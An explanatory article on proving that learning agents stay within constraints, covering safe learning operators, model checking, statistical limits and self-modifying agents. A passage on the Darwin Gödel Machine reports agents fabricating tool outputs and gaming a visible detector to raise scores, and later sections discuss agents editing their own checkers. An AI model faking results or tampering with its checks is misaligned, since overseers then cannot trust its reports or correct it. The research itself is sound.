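# Whether Learning Agents Can Be Shown to Stay Within Pre-Specified Constraints After Learning

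## What does it mean to show that an agent keeps to its constraints after learning?

A learning agent is a program or robot that keeps changing its behaviour after its designers have put it to use. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. It is hard to apply to learning agents because a proof covers only the system examined, and an agent that has learned since then is strictly speaking a different system, about which nobody has proved anything yet. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have studied when the old proof still holds and how much work a new one takes.

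Diana Spears, who signed her earlier papers as Diana Gordon, formalized the problem while working at the US Naval Research Laboratory. She starts from the premise that a designer cannot foresee every circumstance an agent will meet, such as a rover losing its radio or a machine breaking down in an automated factory. In such cases, an agent that can only follow its original plan will do the wrong thing, or nothing, so the designer has to let it revise the plan. But this makes the agent less predictable. According to members of the project behind Soar, an architecture for intelligent agents, even a simple learning mechanism can make a system substantially harder to predict (reported in Gordon 2000, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*).

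She also recounts a 1991 case in which people did the adapting. Electric utilities in New York could not meet demand, so the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its generators to the local grid. By her account, this led to an overload that cut AT&T's power and brought down its regional network, and the failure then spread to communications across the country and to air traffic control. Gordon expected software to make more and more such adaptations.

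She wanted an efficient way to tell "whether the behavior of learning agents remains within the bounds of prespecified constraints" after they have learned something new. This wording is from her book chapter *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (Spears 2006), which Luke Muehlhauser excerpted when he interviewed her for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI. The same sentence appears in her 2000 paper, with a short parenthesis (she calls constraints "properties") where the excerpt has an ellipsis. The idea of a learning step that preserves a constraint dates back to *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon 1998), which dealt with agents that have a finite lifetime, whereas the 2000 paper deals with agents that run indefinitely. *APT Agents* (Gordon 2001), whose title abbreviates "adaptive, predictable and timely",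 restated the programme. The results listed in the 2006 excerpt are those of the 2000 paper.

The plans that Spears studies are finite, so in principle one can always repeat the whole check after every change. Efficiency matters because an agent in the field may have to act before that check has finished.

### Agents, plans and policies

In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a planetary rover or an antivirus program that evolves new defences. Each of Gordon's agents follows a plan, which in her work means a finite-state automaton. The agent starts in a state that the designer has marked as initial and moves between states through transitions. Each transition has a condition that lists the actions that trigger it.

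Suppose a program tidies a user's disk, following a plan with two states, SCANNING and ARCHIVING. In SCANNING, the program may read a file, which leaves it in SCANNING, or copy a file to the archive, which moves it to ARCHIVING. In ARCHIVING, it may only notify the user, which returns it to SCANNING. The plan has no final state, so the program keeps following it for as long as it runs.

Such a plan permits a set of infinite action sequences, such as read, read, copy, notify, read, and so on. Gordon calls this set the "language" of the plan S, written L(S). The plan may permit several actions at a given moment, and Gordon deliberately leaves out how the agent chooses among them, because a proof that covers every permitted sequence holds whatever the agent picks.

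Instead of a plan of this kind, which specifies the actions an agent may take, many later systems have a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes. The policy is often a neural network, such as one that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle.

Learning is any change that experience makes to the plan or policy. Gordon breaks it down into learning operators, which are defined changes such as deleting a transition or allowing a new action in some state. Spears gave Muehlhauser the example of a plan that sends an agent from location 3 to location 4 if the path is clear, the ground is fairly level and the schedule permits. A learning operator might change the destination to location 6. In her own work, an evolutionary algorithm generates the changes as random mutations and keeps those that result in a plan that performs well, but the approach does not depend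 on evolution.

### Constraints: "never" and "eventually"

A constraint is a condition on behaviour that someone fixes before learning and states precisely enough to test. Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, is not precise enough. Weld and Etzioni called in 1994 for agents that obey it, but Gordon holds that someone must first turn it into testable conditions such as "Never delete a user's file." She leaves open which conditions would best express the law.

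Her results concern two classes of constraint. An invariance constraint requires that something never happen, for example that the tidying program never delete a file or that two vehicles never come within a set distance of each other. She writes it as □¬p ("at every step, not p") in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. With several agents, p can be a combination of simultaneous actions, such as a rover delivering data while its lander is transmitting.

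A response constraint requires that whenever one thing happens, another eventually follows. The notation is □(p → ◇q), where p is the trigger, q is the response and ◇ means "eventually". For example, whenever the tidying program copies a file, it must eventually notify the user.

Invariance and response constraints fail in different ways, which matters for learning. A single forbidden action breaks an invariance constraint at an identifiable moment, whereas only an endless sequence in which the response never comes breaks a response constraint, because until then the response might still come. Suppose the tidying program learns to compress files, and the new action keeps it in ARCHIVING. It still never deletes anything, but its plan now permits it to copy a file and then go on compressing forever, so the constraint about notifying the user no longer holds. The program would probably stop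 compressing at some point, but the constraint fails anyway because the plan permits it not to stop.

A response constraint also sets no deadline, so a notice to the user satisfies it no matter how late it arrives. Gordon lists constraints with time limits among the things her method cannot handle, so the method cannot guarantee, for example, that braking happens soon enough.

### What a check establishes

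Gordon writes S ⊨ P ("S satisfies P") when the constraint P is true of every sequence in L(S). Model checking automatically searches all the states that the plan can reach and either proves that S ⊨ P or finds a counterexample, a permitted sequence that violates P.

For an invariance constraint the search is simple. Starting from each initial state, the checker follows every transition and looks for a forbidden action. For other constraints Gordon uses a more general method:

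1. The checker takes a second automaton, one that accepts the sequences violating the constraint.
2. It combines this automaton with the plan, so that only sequences which are both permitted and violating remain.
3. It looks for a loop that the agent can reach and that passes through one of the states marked as bad in the second automaton.

Because the number of states is finite, any endless behaviour must eventually loop. If the checker finds no bad loop, no violating sequence exists. In the tidying program with its new action, the checker would find the loop in which the program only compresses.

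Model checking has caught serious mistakes. Gordon cites a control system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes, in which a model checker found an error that would have made the vibrations worse.

A checking method is sound if it never reports a constraint as satisfied when it is not; a sound checker will not pass the program that can compress for ever. It is complete if it never reports a violation where there is none; a complete checker will not reject the original tidying program. Soundness is the one that safety depends on. A method that is sound but incomplete is merely overcautious, and may turn down a change that would have done no harm. (When Gordon explains why her basic algorithms are both sound and complete, she gives the reason for each under the name of the other, but her definitions are clear.)

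Even a sound check proves only that an agent will keep to its constraints if the world matches the description the proof relies on, which is called the environment model. If a fault in the operating system makes the copy command erase the original, the tidying program will destroy files even though its plan satisfies "never delete". In Gordon's case, the environment model includes the assumptions that all agents act at the same time, once per time step, and that each of them learns correctly which actions the others have taken. Learning does not change whether these assumptions are true, and reverifying the plan does not test them.

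### The question in symbols

Suppose someone has shown that S ⊨ P, and learning then applies an operator o to S, producing a new plan S′ = o(S). The question is whether S′ ⊨ P also holds.

One way to find out whether a plan still satisfies its constraints after learning is reverification, which means examining S′ by running the check again on the whole plan or only on the parts that the change affects. The other is to examine the operator o and prove in advance that S ⊨ P implies S′ ⊨ P for every plan S and every constraint P of some class. Gordon calls an operator with such a proof a safe machine learning operator. An agent can apply it with no further check, however large the plan is, and she regards this as the best one could hope for when the agent has to respond quickly.

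The proof about o shows only that a safe operator preserves a constraint that already held. It gives no assurance if the original plan was faulty or if nobody checked it. Even if S′ ⊨ P, S′ may not be a good plan. A plan that permits no action sequences satisfies every constraint, because it has no sequence that could violate one, so Gordon wants the learner to check separately that L(S′) is not empty. An agent whose plan does permit some action sequences can also keep to all its constraints and still be useless.

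### During learning, after one step, after all later steps

Someone who promises that a learning agent "stays within its constraints" may have quite different periods in mind.

The statement S′ ⊨ P concerns a single step of learning. It covers everything the agent may do under S′, but only until the next change to S′.

The claim that an agent breaks no constraint *while* it is learning is a separate one. When an agent learns by trial and error, the trials are themselves behaviour. A walking robot may learn a gait that never takes it over the edge of a staircase, but fall down the stairs repeatedly while learning it. Gordon avoids much of this difficulty by dividing learning into two phases. Before deployment, the evolutionary algorithm evolves a population of plans from random ones, and can do this in simulation, where a bad plan hurts nobody. After deployment, the agent has one plan and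 changes it by one operator at a time. The constraint then holds throughout, provided that the agent does not act on S′ until S′ has passed its check. If the check is slow, the agent must either stop or continue with a plan that no longer suits its circumstances, which is a large part of why speed matters so much to Gordon.

The most ambitious claim covers all future learning, and safe operators make it possible to prove this claim by induction. If P is true of the initial plan, and every later change comes from an operator that preserves P, then P is true of every plan the agent will ever have. The proof doesn't require knowing in advance which changes the agent will make, or how many. The condition is strict, though, because a single change from outside the proven set ends the guarantee until someone checks again that P holds.

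An agent that reverifies its changes offers a weaker guarantee. Its designers can promise that it will never act on a plan that has failed the check, provided every change goes through the checker. They cannot promise that the agent will find an acceptable change when it needs one. Gordon also assumes that each agent applies one operator at a time and that multiple agents take turns learning. She leaves for later the question of how best to recheck a batch of changes made together.

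### Proof for every case, or a bound on the probability

S ⊨ P either holds or it doesn't, so a violation that will happen tomorrow counts the same as one that would require a billion unlikely choices in a row. Many guarantees for learning systems are weaker and only limit the probability of a violation.

A common way to show this is with a confidence bound, a statement computed from data that holds except with a chosen probability of error. If an agent's true rate of violation were one in a thousand or more, the chance of it completing 3,000 independent trial runs without a violation would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Such a clean record therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. The remaining 5 per cent is the risk that the trials were lucky and this limit on the violation rate is wrong.

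The difference between a proof and a bound grows when the agent learns. The 3,000 runs are evidence about the agent that produced them, under the conditions of those runs. If the agent changes, designers need either new runs or an argument that the old ones still apply. A proof by induction is as strong after a thousand safe steps as after one, but the risks of error in separate bounds can add up. If each of twenty successive updates has its own bound at 95 per cent confidence, the risks may sum to 100 per cent, and the twenty bounds together then guarantee nothing. Designers who want a bound to last through many updates need much higher confidence at each one.

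Proof is not always the better choice, however. A proof of S ⊨ P needs a model that a checker can search, and some agents choose at random by design, so one can at best limit the probability of a violation. Gordon acknowledges that her method does not handle probabilistic plans and names this as an extension to pursue.

### Verify, field, learn, reverify, repair

Gordon combines these pieces into a cycle. A human designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm produces them in simulation. A model checker then verifies the plans against the constraints, and any that violate them are repaired before the agents are deployed. Once deployed, the agents act and, when necessary, learn. After each change, S′ ⊨ P must still hold. If the change came from a safe operator, the agent carries on. Otherwise, one agent quickly reverifies the new plan. If several agents with separate plans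 have to coordinate, that agent must first combine their plans into a joint plan, because the constraints apply to what the agents do together. If the check fails, the counterexample is used to decide what to do next. The cycle continues for as long as the agents run.

The response to a failed check is the least developed part of the approach. Gordon describes two options: the agent can return to the plan it had before learning and try a different operator, or it can keep what it has learned and repair the plan in some other way. The 2000 paper leaves plan repair to future research. Returning to the old plan is always possible, and that plan still satisfies P. But the agent changed it for a reason, such as a broken transmitter, and if every alternative also fails the check, the agent is left with a plan that satisfies the constraints but no longer accomplishes its task. By the time of her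 interview with Muehlhauser, Spears had come to lean towards checking agents as they run, and she told him that self-repair was the most important topic still to explore in depth.

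## Why is it hard to promise anything about an agent that will go on learning?

### Proofs about a world that nobody foresaw

Designers let an agent learn because they cannot foresee everything it will meet. But a proof about what the agent will do over time relies on a model of the environment, which can include only what the designers foresaw. When the world differs from the model, the agent will probably need to learn, and the proof may no longer apply.

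Proving that an agent will stay within a constraint further into the future requires a fuller model of its environment, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). In their example, a robot with a laser range sensor has an obstacle straight ahead, and the constraint is that it never chooses "forward" in this situation, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. A checker can establish this from the policy alone, because the constraint covers only the choice of action. But the robot might turn left, as the constraint allows, and run into a wall a few seconds later. To rule that out, the checker has to follow the policy and the environment together over many steps. This requires a model of how the environment responds, or at least a cautious approximation, which gets looser with each step ahead.

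Learning makes this worse because a policy partly determines which situations the agent encounters. A robot that learns a shortcut will receive sensor readings it has never had before, even if nothing in the building has changed, and the model may be wrong about that part of the building.

The best reply is a model that assumes little. Gordon uses one in her example of a lander and two rovers on another planet. Each plan must specify a next state for every action the other agents might take, so the proof covers all their choices and nobody has to predict them. One constraint is that a rover never delivers data while the lander is transmitting. If the lander's transmitter breaks, learning can delete the transmit action from the plan, and this constraint still holds even though no designer foresaw the damage.

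However, a model that makes fewer assumptions allows more situations, so fewer constraints can be proved. If the model allows wind of any strength, nobody can prove that a drone will stay on course. Designers have to set a limit, and the proof does not cover stronger winds. Control theory offers safety certificates, which are functions that show a system cannot leave a safe region, but designers often have to learn these from data too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden" and add modelling assumptions of their own. The promise therefore still depends on the environment model, though an agent may be able to monitor whether the world still fits it.

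### Turning a rule into a constraint

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone has to decide what the agent must not do. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes two agents that cause harm while following their orders. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backups.

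Their remedy is an instruction to the agent's planner, dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition on the world. Let W₀ be the state of the world before the agent acts and Wⱼ its state after the agent's jth action. A sequence of actions satisfies the instruction if, for every j and every object x,

W₀ ⊨ C(x) implies Wⱼ ⊨ C(x).

In the disk example, C(x) is "x is on tape or x is still a file". The planner finds that deleting paper.tex would make C false for that file, so it can either copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If it finds no safe plan, the agent should refuse the order. A weaker instruction, restore(C), only requires the agent to put things back by the time it finishes, for example by recompressing files it uncompressed. A direct order overrides restore(C).

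Gordon's version, "Never delete a user's file", is an invariance constraint on actions. An agent that reformats the disk takes no action called "delete", but the file is still lost. Weld and Etzioni's instruction would also rule out reformatting, because it concerns the state of the disk. But their planner can detect the danger only if each action's description lists everything the action changes, so a more faithful constraint requires a more detailed environment model. An agent that overwrites the file with blanks satisfies both versions, since the file still exists.

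A learning agent may also acquire actions that did not exist when people wrote the constraint. For example, an agent forbidden to delete files might learn to encrypt them. Whether encryption counts as deletion depends on who holds the key and what the user wanted, and no theorem about plans can answer that question.

Some parts of Asimov's law cannot be translated into instructions for an agent, such as the ban on letting people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their instructions to cover this, but saw that the agent might start tidying up while the user was still working, or neglect its task to keep looking for dangers. Matters of degree are also difficult. Some tasks can't be done without causing damage, but to be sure of causing as little as possible, the agent might have to examine every plan.

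They also deliberately chose constraints that forbid only new violations, so if a file that should be private is already readable by others, the agent may leave it that way. In return, these constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. With ordinary constraints, whether a set is consistent is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

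The notation is another source of error. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in an office building that must never be in the conference room while it is busy. The formula □(busy → ¬inside) expresses this. Without the brackets, □busy → ¬inside is usually read to mean that if the room is busy for ever, the agent is not inside it at the first step. A model checker would not catch this mistake, because it checks only the formula it is given.

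Even the right formula relies on a labelling function, which specifies whether "busy" is true in each state. In a real building, a camera might supply the label. If the camera's software keeps learning what an occupied room looks like, what the constraint means in practice can change even though the formula stays the same.

Still, nobody can show that an agent follows a rule that is too vague to test. Weld and Etzioni also considered utility functions, which can express degrees of harm because they give every state of the world a value. But the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of an acceptable one, which could mean examining every plan. They preferred a weaker language that a planner could handle. This seems the right choice for harms that people can name in advance. If someone notices a gap later, they can add a constraint, but the agent's current plan then needs a full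 check against it because the earlier proofs were about other constraints.

### What a clean record cannot establish

Designers who have no model they trust cannot always show that an agent is safe by letting it gather experience and examining its record, because for some constraints no record is long enough.

Two worlds can look the same to an agent even though the forbidden event never happens in one and happens with a probability of one in a million at every step in the other. If the agent completes 10,000 steps without a violation, that record is hardly any evidence against the second world, which would produce it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 0.99. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely beforehand should still give the second a probability of 49.75 per cent.

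In the second world, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent after a million steps and approaches 1 as n grows. An agent that runs forever is therefore certain to break the constraint in the second world, though it never would in the first. Three million steps without a violation would rule out the second world with 95 per cent confidence, but not a third world in which the probability of a violation at each step is one in a billion.

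Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove a general result of this kind. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error in an environment whose probabilities it does not know. LTL is linear temporal logic, the notation in which Gordon writes her constraints. They ask for a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will after a certain number of trials have a policy whose chance of satisfying the constraint is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee must hold in every environment, and the number of trials may grow only polynomially with the size of the environment and with the accuracy and confidence required.

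They prove that a constraint is learnable in this sense if and only if there is some horizon H such that the first H steps always determine whether the agent has satisfied it. This rules out both "never do X" and "eventually do X", because for any H, the agent might first do X at step H + 1.

The proof also relies on a pair of worlds. From a starting state, the agent can take either of two actions. In the first world, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and action 2 leads to a bad state with probability p; in the second world it is the other way round. If neither happens, the agent stays where it is. Until it has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess which action is the right one. The probability that it has left within N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, from which it follows that

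N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 5 per cent and p = one in a million, this comes to 2.3 million trials, and N grows without limit as p shrinks. The agent does not know p, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on worlds like these with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of trials needed for a 90 per cent chance of success rose steeply as p fell.

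The theorem is about finding a good policy, whereas the example of the 10,000 clean steps is about judging behaviour that stays fixed. Both problems arise because a finite record cannot distinguish a tiny probability from zero, and over an unlimited life that difference can determine whether the agent ever violates a constraint. Constraints that can be checked without experience avoid this problem. For example, a model checker can determine from a plan whether it permits the delete action. The plan alone is not enough to determine whether a car will ever hit a pedestrian, because that also depends on what pedestrians do.

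Stronger assumptions restore learnability, and the simplest is a finite horizon. If the operators will retire the agent after another 10,000 steps, the chance of a violation before then is about 1 per cent even in the worse of the two worlds, so it matters little which world the agent is in. An event too rare to appear in a long record is also unlikely to occur in a future of similar length.

Alternatively, designers may know something about the probabilities. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that works if one can state the smallest probability of any possible transition. Suppose every possible event has at least a one in a thousand chance of occurring at each step. The chance of not seeing a possible event in 10,000 steps is then at most about one in 22,000, so an event that hasn't occurred by then is almost certainly impossible. Another algorithm needs to know how long the environment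 takes to reach a steady state. Designers must get this knowledge from somewhere other than the agent's record, such as the engineering of a component, which makes it one more part of the environment model.

Another option is to make a weaker promise. Some algorithms report whatever accuracy they have reached, which may be none. Others use a relaxed version of the constraint with adjustable parameters. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a condition under which objectives are learnable, but notes that the relaxed versions match the original constraint only in a limit that no algorithm reaches.

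For most machines, the finite horizon seems the best of these options. No agent runs forever, and people can use a promise such as "less than a 1 per cent chance of a violation in ten years". But learning can still invalidate that promise, as it can any bound drawn from trial runs.

### What no checker can decide

Computability theory sets a further limit, because no checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever deletes a user's file. Suppose one could. Take any program M that has no access to the user's files, and add a line that deletes one of them once M has finished. The combined program deletes a file if and only if M stops, so the checker could also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the argument to every property of what a program computes, except trivial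 ones that all programs have or all lack.

This limit doesn't apply to Gordon's plans because they have finitely many states, so a model checker's search always ends. Every real computer is also finite, but in practice this helps only if designers keep the part they need to check small. A single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible contents, while one of the largest systems model-checked by 2000 had 10¹²⁰ states. Joint plans grow exponentially with the number of agents, and for neural networks even checking a single decision can be very hard.

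Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that is sound but incomplete. Such a checker can keep an agent within its constraints by approving a change only when it finds a proof that the changed agent will satisfy them. However, it may reject nearly everything worth learning.

### An agent that can rewrite its own checker

In Gordon's approach, the plan changes but the checker does not. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program without this separation. It may rewrite its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, the quantity it is designed to maximise. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to implement the idea until powerful agents based on language models arrived.

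Each change a Gödel machine makes to itself comes with a proof that the change will raise utility. This protects a constraint only if the utility function penalises violations heavily enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", their name for agents that approve successors built on the same pattern as themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot know in advance which actions the successor will take, so it needs a general assurance that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

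Löb's theorem states that if a formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. A consistent T can therefore prove that statement only for conclusions it already proves, and cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system whose reliability T can prove, but that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

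The best reply is to keep the checker fixed and outside the agent. People use ordinary mathematics to convince themselves once that the checker is sound. After that, the checker only has to determine whether S′ ⊨ P for each new plan. No system has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The drawback is that the agent cannot improve the checker, and any fault in it remains.

An agent that can remove its checker may have no reason to do so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent's incentive to modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent built to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has such an incentive. An agent will not modify itself if it considers the effects of doing so and judges them by its current utility function. But the proof assumes that the agent knows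 what its modifications will do, and an agent that is still learning often doesn't know this.

The self-modifying agents built so far use tests instead of the proofs Schmidhuber wanted. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, hold that most changes cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Their system is a programming agent that rewrites its own Python code, including its tools and its way of working, while the language model behind it stays the same. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from open-source software, compared with 20 per cent at the start.

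These scores measure competence. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They did not try to prove that any version kept to a constraint.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on where the checker should be. The agents sometimes made up the output of tools they had never run, and the researchers set the system to eliminate this. They hid the code that detected the made-up output from the agents. When they left it visible, the agents more often raised their scores without solving the problem. The agents also could not change the procedure for choosing which agents to modify.

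Later systems can change more of themselves. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also rewrite the procedures that propose and apply modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a "Gödel Agent" that patches its own code.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give a precise answer, for one kind of guarantee, to how much tests can show about a learner that keeps changing itself. One of their examples is an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and moves to a higher degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. Each step looks like progress, but a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite set of data, so a good fit eventually stops being evidence that the agent will classify new numbers correctly.

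The VC dimension of a family of classification rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. According to one theorem about self-modifying agents, learning guarantees that hold for any distribution of data survive if and only if the set of all rules the agent could ever reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. In the model behind the theorem, the agent makes only changes that it has proved will immediately raise its utility. It can still lose the guarantees, for instance if its utility function rewards flexibility. So a correct proof that a change raises utility does not show that the learning guarantees will survive the change.

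Wang and colleagues propose two gates that every change must pass. The new version must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family of rules that has limited VC dimension and that people chose before looking at those data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least an amount τ. If the agent starts with an error of 30 per cent, the best rule in the family has 10 per cent, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes. A single confidence bound covers the whole family, so the risk that the guarantee is wrong does not add up from one change to the next the way it would with separate bounds.

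This is about as strong as a guarantee from tests can be, but it limits only the average error. A rule that fails once in a million cases can pass both gates. The proof also assumes that the data always come from the same distribution, which is doubtful for an agent that has to learn because its world has changed.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from this work, that self-improving agents may become impossible to correct and that safety research should therefore focus more on whether an agent remains teachable than on whether it complies today. The theorem does not establish this, because an agent that is no longer guaranteed to learn under every possible distribution may still learn well from the corrections that people actually give it.

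The two gates protect nothing if the agent can edit them. Wang and colleagues suggest making them unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or allowing only edits that preserve the same limit on flexibility. Each safeguard would then need its own safeguard, and they do not claim to have solved this regress. A fixed checker outside the agent ends it only if the agent cannot reach the checker. "Never alter the checker" is itself an invariance constraint, and proving that an agent that writes and runs its own code will satisfy it requires a model of the computer, the network and the people with access to them.

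## Which changes made by learning can never break a constraint?

An agent that changes its plan only through safe learning operators never has to stop for a check. Gordon defined a family of operators, which are changes that learning can make to a plan, and worked out whether each one could ever break an invariance or a response constraint. Her running example is a small expedition to another planet.

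### Two rovers and a lander

The far rover, F, collects samples and data and delivers them to the intermediary rover, I, which takes them to the lander, L. The lander also transmits data to Earth. At every time step, all three machines choose an action at once, observe what the others did, and move to their next states. Gordon kept their plans simple for the sake of illustration:

| Machine and state | What it may do | Where it goes next |
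|---|---|---|
| F, COLLECTING | collect or deliver | stays if it collects while I delivers, otherwise DELIVERING |
| F, DELIVERING | deliver | COLLECTING if I delivers, otherwise stays |
| I, RECEIVING | receive | DELIVERING if F delivers while L transmits, otherwise stays |
| I, DELIVERING | deliver | stays if L transmits, otherwise RECEIVING |
| L, TRANSMITTING | transmit or pause | stays if I delivers; if I receives, RECEIVING after transmitting and PAUSING after pausing |
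| L, PAUSING | pause | RECEIVING if I receives, TRANSMITTING if I delivers |
| L, RECEIVING | receive | TRANSMITTING if I receives, stays if I delivers |

F starts in COLLECTING and I in RECEIVING, while L may start in any of its states.

Constraint P1 is that I never delivers while L transmits, since the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data to Earth. This is an invariance constraint, □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit). Constraint P2 is that whenever F delivers, L eventually receives. This is a response constraint, □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive).

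Both constraints apply to the joint plan of the three machines. Each state of the joint plan is a triple, such as (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), and a joint transition is possible only if the conditions in all three plans hold at once. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states and 12 joint actions. Gordon doubts that most readers could tell from looking at the plans whether P1 and P2 hold. She used a model checker to verify that both do.

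P1 holds because rover I moves to DELIVERING only when F delivers while L transmits, and the same joint action sends L from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING. L is therefore receiving when I delivers at the next step. P2 holds because L reaches RECEIVING within two steps, whatever it does in TRANSMITTING. Changing any one of the plans could disrupt this timing.

### The operators

Gordon's program stores each plan as a table with a row for every state and a column for every joint action. Each entry is the agent's next state, or 0 if the plan forbids that joint action in that state. For example, in the lander's TRANSMITTING row, the entry for "F collects, I receives, L transmits" is RECEIVING. The entry is 0 for every joint action in which L receives, because L may not receive in that state.

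The transition condition M(v, w) is the set of joint actions that take the agent from state v to state w. Four primitive operators change these sets. In each case, z is a set of one or more joint actions.

- *Delete* removes a transition, so that M(v, w) becomes empty.
- *Specialise* removes z from M(v, w) but leaves at least one joint action in it.
- *Add* creates a transition by putting z into an M(v, w) that was empty.
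- *Generalise* puts z into an M(v, w) that already contained something else.

In the table, deleting and specialising both replace entries with 0. Generalising replaces a 0 with a next state that already appears in the row, while adding replaces a 0 with a next state that is new to the row.

The two-step operators take z off one transition and put it on another transition out of the same state, which replaces one next state with another. The first step either deletes or specialises, and the second either adds or generalises, so there are four combinations. Another operator, which Gordon calls *stay*, moves z to the transition from v back to v. For example, if rover I gets stuck at the lander, it can use *stay* to remain in DELIVERING instead of returning to RECEIVING. Her most general operator, *change*, covers all of these.

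Two other operators, *delete action* and *add action*, remove or add one of the agent's own actions in a given state, which may affect several transitions at once. Gordon leaves out the creation and removal of states, because constraints concern actions and a new state makes no difference until transitions lead to it. She also leaves out changes to the vocabulary of actions, such as merging several actions into a more abstract one, which she had covered in 1998. She thinks any learning method for plans of this type will probably be composed of the operators on her list.

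### Restriction preserves every constraint

Gordon's first two theorems compare the sequences that a plan permits before and after a change. Theorem 1 is about whole transitions and Theorem 2 about their conditions, but the argument is the same:

1. Suppose S ⊨ P, so that P is true of every sequence in L(S).
2. Let S′ be the plan after a deletion or a specialisation, and take any sequence that S′ permits. The agent can follow it using only what is left of the old transitions.
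3. S contained all of those transitions, with the same or wider conditions, so S permitted the sequence too. Hence L(S′) ⊆ L(S).
4. Since P is true of everything in L(S), it is true of everything in L(S′), and therefore S′ ⊨ P.

The argument holds for any P, so delete, specialise and delete action are safe for every constraint that temporal logic can express. But adding and generalising can enlarge L(S) with sequences that nobody has checked. The simplest violation occurs when learning adds a reachable transition whose condition is the forbidden action.

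Deleting a transition cannot break a response constraint, even if it cuts the path from the trigger to the response, though Gordon acknowledges that it is natural to suspect otherwise. For example, the disk-tidying program can leave ARCHIVING only by notifying the user. Suppose the notification system breaks, and learning deletes the transition for notifying. The program can no longer reach the response, but the constraint still holds because L(S′) contains only endless sequences, and the only one left is read, read, read, …, which never triggers the constraint.

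But a program that follows this plan one action at a time can still copy a file, enter ARCHIVING and then have no permitted next action, so the user is never told about the copy. The theorem does not cover this case, because L(S′) does not include sequences that stop.

Gordon excludes such dead ends by assuming that the learner keeps every plan *complete*, meaning it always gives the agent a next state, whatever the other agents do. The learner has to check this for each state it changes. Her separate check that L(S′) is not empty would not exclude the dead ends, because the program can still read for ever.

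Completeness also limits what an agent can delete. The lander can give up transmitting, but it cannot stop rover I from receiving. If learning removed only the lander's transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING, the lander would have no next state after transmitting while rover I received. The delete-action operator avoids this by removing one of the agent's own actions from every transition out of the state, though the state must have another action left. The two-step operators avoid it by giving the agent a different next state.

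### "Never" constraints and what the agent can reach

The two-step operators both add and remove something, so the argument about shrinking sets does not apply to them. Gordon proves separately that some of them preserve invariance constraints.

She calls an action accessible if some path from an initial state leads to a transition that includes it. The invariance constraint □¬p means that no action satisfying p is accessible. According to Theorem 3, an operator is guaranteed to preserve every invariance constraint if and only if it can never make a new action accessible. An invariance constraint applies to each step separately, so if the old sequences contained no forbidden actions and the new ones contain only actions from the old ones, the new sequences also satisfy the constraint, whatever order the actions come in. Conversely, an operator that can make new actions accessible can make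 a forbidden one accessible.

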